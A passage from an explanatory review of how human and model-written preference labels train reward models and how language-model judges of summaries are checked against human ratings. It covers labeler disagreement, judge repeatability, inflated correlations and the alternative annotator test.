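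A project can also collect several labels and keep those that agree. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot responses from over 6,400 people. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

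The weighted kappa of the remaining scores was 0.89, which is high, but we can infer little about the labelers from it. If five people chose among the six scores at random, at least three of their scores would always be on the same side of zero, and so within two points of each other. The filter would therefore keep every pair, and the kappa of the remaining scores would still be above 0.8.

The reward models' performance is better evidence that the labels were good. The best model chose the correct response in 82.4% of cases on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier model.

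The same project hints at how different groups of labelers can shape a reward model. Scale AI supplied the labelers for general, science and coding questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for other languages. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on each group's labels. When choosing between a correct and an incorrect response that were both short, each model was right about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the model trained on Scale's labels, but only to 78.3% for the model trained on Translated's.

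The two groups judged different questions and responses, so their tastes may not explain the result. A reward model trained on both sets of labels did worse on RM-Bench and a second benchmark than a model trained on either set alone.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that verified labels with clear preferences substantially improved reward models on every benchmark it used. This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience with filtering. But the benchmarks consist of pairs with a strong preference for one response, which favors models trained on similar pairs. Filtering may also help more when the original labels are worse than OpenAI's were. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to almost 50%. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so the highest estimates probably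 count some differences of taste as errors.

### Experts, crowdworkers and lasting disagreement

The MultiPref dataset allows a direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers. It contains 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even on these relatively easy pairs, the experts and crowdworkers gave different answers 23.6% of the time. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the rest of the 23.6%, one group called a tie and the other did not. Over the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so choosing experts does not by itself provide a single standard.

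Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six chatbots in the same order even though they disagreed on individual pairs, because many of the disagreements canceled out in the averages. Jha expects these disagreements to matter more for reward models, which learn from individual pairs, but did not train any. If the disagreements are random, a reward model trained on either group's labels should learn much the same ranking. If crowdworkers consistently prefer, say, the more confident response, the two reward models would differ.

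Much of the disagreement in such data appears to be about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labelers preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. The researchers classified the causes of disagreement in a sample of 50 such pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and factual or other errors played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

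Standard reward models did not reflect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The rewards it predicted for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when they had strong and opposite preferences. A chatbot trained with such a model gets almost as much reward for taking one side of a divisive question as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

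They then compared three ways of using the labels. The first kept only the majority's choice, and the second treated every label as a separate training example. The third had the reward model predict each response's average score and how much people's scores would vary. The table gives results for MultiPref, then HelpSteer2. The last column shows how well each model told divisive pairs from the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

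| Training method | Accuracy on individual labels | Detecting divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 66.3% / 68.3% | 0.46 / 0.48 |
| Every label | 64.8% / 67.8% | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% / 68.4% | 0.62 / 0.58 |

Accuracy was practically the same for all three, given that each test used only 500 pairs. Training on every label reduced the model's confidence, as expected from the loss. On MultiPref pairs where labelers agreed, its average predicted probability for the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. But the model became less confident in general, without learning which pairs people disagree on. Predicting the spread helped identify those pairs, though a score of about 0.6 is still far from reliable.

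*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also keeps the split by using the share of votes as the label, with a tie counted as half a vote for each side. Three votes to one becomes a target of 0.75. With the standard loss function, this gives the same average loss as training on the four votes separately, so it preserves how divided the labelers were but adds no information about why they disagreed.

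A majority vote discards the minority's labels, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that this can leave some social groups underrepresented. It cites experiments by Ali and others in which the trained model's behavior depended on the mix of labelers and on how their disagreements were handled.

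## Checking model judges against human judgments

A reward model learns from thousands of human choices before it can score a summary. A general language model can judge without that training if the prompt describes the criteria, so researchers now often use one in place of human judges. They usually justify this by reporting a correlation between the model's scores and human scores, but that correlation depends on who the human judges were, which summaries were scored and how the scores were averaged.

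### How a model judge works

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt for a model judge. It tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and gives it the source, the summary and one question each about clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The model must score each aspect from 1 to 5 and explain each score in a sentence or two, with evidence from the summary.

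Another common method, G-Eval (2023), uses a separate prompt for each aspect and calls for only a score. Its definitions come from SummEval, with so little rewording that the consistency prompt still includes the phrase "annotators were also asked."

The same prompt can produce different scores each time it is run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models judge each summary three times for factual consistency with its source. The table shows how well each model agreed with itself and how often it matched the human labels. Accuracy is calculated separately for consistent and inconsistent summaries and then averaged, so guessing would give 50%.

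| Model | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off a model judge's randomness makes its scores repeatable but no more accurate. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs doesn't help much either. Most of Qwen's mistakes recur from run to run, so a majority of three was right 80.6% of the time, rather than the roughly 89% expected if its errors were independent.

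### What a correlation of 0.98 can mean

In *VoxSumm*, Jeon, Maltais and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest correlations between a model's scores and human ratings, an "overall" 0.98. They had models summarize spoken news articles in one sentence in another language, then had Gemini 3.5 Flash score summaries using G-Eval's prompts. To check those scores, they hired three freelancers each for French, Korean and Amharic, who rated 100 summaries per language.

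Jeon and colleagues don't say whether their correlation of 0.98 is between single scores or averages. It is very unlikely to be for single summaries on one aspect, because errors in the human scores limit how high that correlation can be. Even a perfect judge could reach 0.98 only if each freelancer's scores had a reliability of about 0.89. SummEval's experts had a reliability of 0.71, which they reached only after seeing each other's scores.

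They more likely compared averages for each language and aspect, which would give 12 points at most. There is a further problem if they combined the aspects, because the freelancers and the model scored fluency from 1 to 3 and everything else from 1 to 5. These invented averages show what that can do:

| Aspect | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Consistency (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
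| Relevance (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Fluency (1–3) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The model ranks the first three aspects in the opposite order from people, and the correlation over those three is −1. Adding fluency raises it to 0.98. The real judge may be much better than this, but the published figure can't show that. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote all the summaries, so the check can't show whether the judge ranks different systems correctly or favors models from its own family.

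Nguyen and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 1.0 between model and human ratings of coverage on patent summaries. People rated 180 summaries by six systems, and a tau of 1.0 is plausible only if it compares the systems' average scores. If two neighboring systems swapped places in one ranking, tau would drop to 0.87. The systems also differed widely. Several mostly copied phrases from the patent, and one turned the abbreviation "RIBS" into "bribs". Nguyen and colleagues found that on long documents the model judges were inconsistent and some of their accuracy scores were practically unrelated to people's.

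### What a fair test needs

The choice of human judges can affect a model's measured agreement with humans more than the choice of model does. Cong and colleagues had seven models with at least 7 billion parameters rate SummEval's summaries, then estimated each summary's quality from the models' scores. These estimates correlated at 0.41 with estimates from all eight human judges, but at 0.69 with estimates from the three experts alone. The crowdworkers' scores were unrelated to the experts', so a model could not match both groups well.

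A fair test also needs several people to rate each summary, so that the model's correlation with human scores can be compared with another person's. Suppose three experts' scores each have a reliability of 0.41, the figure for SummEval's experts before they saw each other's ratings. A fourth, equally reliable expert would then correlate at about 0.53 with their average. With the second-round figure of 0.71, from after they had seen each other's ratings, the fourth expert would reach 0.79. A model that correlated at 0.6 with the experts' average would look better than an expert by the first standard and much worse by the second. The second standard is unfair to the model, which was not given the other experts' scores.

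The summaries used to check a judge should come from current systems. SummEval's come from systems built in 2019 or earlier. Some of those systems were much worse than others, and bad summaries are easy to pick out. If the spread in quality were half as wide and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.69 would fall to about 0.43, even if the human scores contained no error. SummEval is also public, so its scores may be in the judge's training data.

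A study should report results for individual summaries as well as for system averages, because a judge that ranks systems well may still be unreliable on a particular summary.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror set out a procedure for comparing a model judge with a human one. It requires at least three human judges and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all scored.

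1. Leave out one person, judge A.
2. For each summary, measure how far the model's score is from the remaining people's scores, and how far A's score is from them.
3. Count how often the model is at least as close as A, and how often A is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than A's minus an allowance.
5. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

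Suppose judges A, B and C give a summary 3, 4 and 4, and the model gives it 4. When A is left out, the model matches B and C while A is a point away, so the model is closer to them. When B or C is left out, the model ties with that judge because both gave the summary a 4.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is. Calderon and colleagues recommend 20 percentage points when the people are experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowdworkers. A model can therefore win against someone better. If the model is at least as close as A on 70% of summaries and A is at least as close as the model on 80%, the 10-point gap is within the 20-point allowance for experts. The result wouldn't be significant with 100 summaries, but it would be with 300.

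The allowance can determine whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset with allowances above 30 points, but all four failed on every dataset but one with allowances below 5 points. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results.

None of six models from 2024 passed on SummEval when the prompt contained only instructions. Two of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, passed when the prompt also included four scored examples, which helped them use the scale the way the experts had.

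For consistency, the experts gave nearly all summaries a 5, while most models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed the test. Mistral, a small model, passed because it also gave mostly 5s, though its scores over all aspects correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. A judge can pass on such data even if it can't detect errors, so researchers need to check separately how well it rates the rare bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight.

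### Newer models take a newer test

The original test requires the same people to judge every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human scores for each, replaces one score with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if we can be confident that its scores raise disagreement by less than 10%. For SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60 on the sample used, so disagreement was 0.40 and alpha could fall by at most 0.04, to 0.56.

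| Who scored the summaries | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.60 |
| Two experts and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 |
| Two experts and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 |
| Two experts and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 |
| Two experts and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.54 |
| Two experts and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.52 |
| Two experts and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts more closely than they agreed with each other, even though the experts had conferred. This is a big improvement on the 2024 models, unless Gemini learned SummEval's scores in training. The two GPT-5.6 models agreed with the experts less closely than the experts agreed with each other, so a strong general model isn't automatically a good judge of summaries.

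Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 35% of cases, or 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass. The test worked well on one dataset of photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

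Careless human judges make the test easier to pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among untested crowdworkers fell below 0.2 in some of the summary studies. Many papers don't report agreement, so readers often can't check it. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the human judges.

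### Where models beat crowdworkers, and where they fail

When only one trusted expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether the model or less expert people agree more closely with that expert. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports this comparison for 522 customer support cases. An expert auditor marked yes or no for whether each summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. GPT-4o matched the auditor better than a majority vote of human annotators did on almost every measure, and was about 15 times faster.

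The gap was even larger in *A Needle in a Haystack*, where GPT-4 agreed closely with the experts, while the screened crowdworkers hardly agreed with them at all. Both studies used narrow questions about what a text contains, which models seem to handle well.

Weaker evidence suggests that models can do better than experts. For *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark of legal writing, experts and a model scored arguments using the same instructions. A qualified reviewer then rated the scores and on average preferred the model's. But the reviewer was one of the benchmark's authors, who had also developed the model judge.

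Models do worse when they have to locate errors. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two people and two models mark erroneous passages in summaries. In one set, the people marked 176 and 154 passages, GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked 85. The more lenient of two agreement scores was 0.34 between the two people, but only 0.19 between GPT-4o and one of them and 0.26 between GPT-4o and the other. In another set, GPT-4o matched one of the people almost as well as the other person did (0.27 against 0.28), though it marked about twice as many passages. The two people agreed too little to be a good standard, so some of GPT-4o's extra marks may be errors that they missed.

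A test with a known answer avoids that problem. *SAUCE* (2026) describes one for FineSurE, a method in which a model extracts key facts and checks a summary against them. When the facts came from the summary being tested, the summary should have scored 100% for faithfulness, but it didn't. *SAUCE* concludes that using models to judge meaning is inherently unreliable. One method's failure is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since *SAUCE* proposes a rival method.

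Cong and colleagues found that models and people have trouble with different summaries. They called a case hard for a group if its members' scores were unusually far from what a statistical model of their ratings predicted. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Researchers who send people only the summaries on which several models disagree may therefore miss many that people would find difficult.

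Models may also favor their own writing. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which models gave higher scores to their own output or that of similar models, and another in which using one model to evaluate another produced a bias against better texts, including human-written ones. But a preference for model-written text is a bias only if it is mistaken. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, model judges consistently rated human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, as people did. The model judges partly favored the models' summaries on coherence and conciseness, but people also rated two of the models above human writers for coherence. To detect self-preference, researchers need people to judge the same summaries as the model judges, and those summaries need to come from several model families.

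### Preference labels written by models

A model that can judge summaries can also supply the preference labels that train a summarizer. Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one summarizer on preference labels from people and another on labels from a language model. In about 70% of cases, people preferred each summarizer to a baseline that had learned only by imitation. They liked the two summarizers equally well.

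That result fits how random errors affect a reward model. Human labels contain many random errors, so a model's labels can be as useful without being perfect. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, as Qwen did, so collecting a million labels from one model is like collecting them all from one person.

Newer models differ in how well they could replace a human labeler. On the chatbot comparisons in MultiPref, agreement among three people's labels, measured by alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using either GPT-5.6 model instead lowered it to 0.24. A model that passes overall may still not represent every group. On conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed against the whole pool of judges, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx judges.

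One response is to divide the comparisons between people and a model. *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), which Omar and colleagues cite, presents a method that learns which comparisons to send to each.

Another approach uses the judge's comments directly, without training. In *LLM-ReSum*, a model scores a summary, explains any score below 4, and rewrites the summary to fix the problems, up to three times. Three graduate students preferred the final version to the first draft in 89% of cases. They did not compare it with a rewrite made without the comments, so some of the improvement may come from rewriting alone.

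Using the same model to write the labels and judge the results would repeat a problem from OpenAI's 2019 project, where the labelers who had trained the summarizer also evaluated it. A model from another family is a better check, though it may make similar errors if it was trained on similar data. People who took no part in the labeling can catch errors that both models share, if they have the time and skill to compare the summary with its source.
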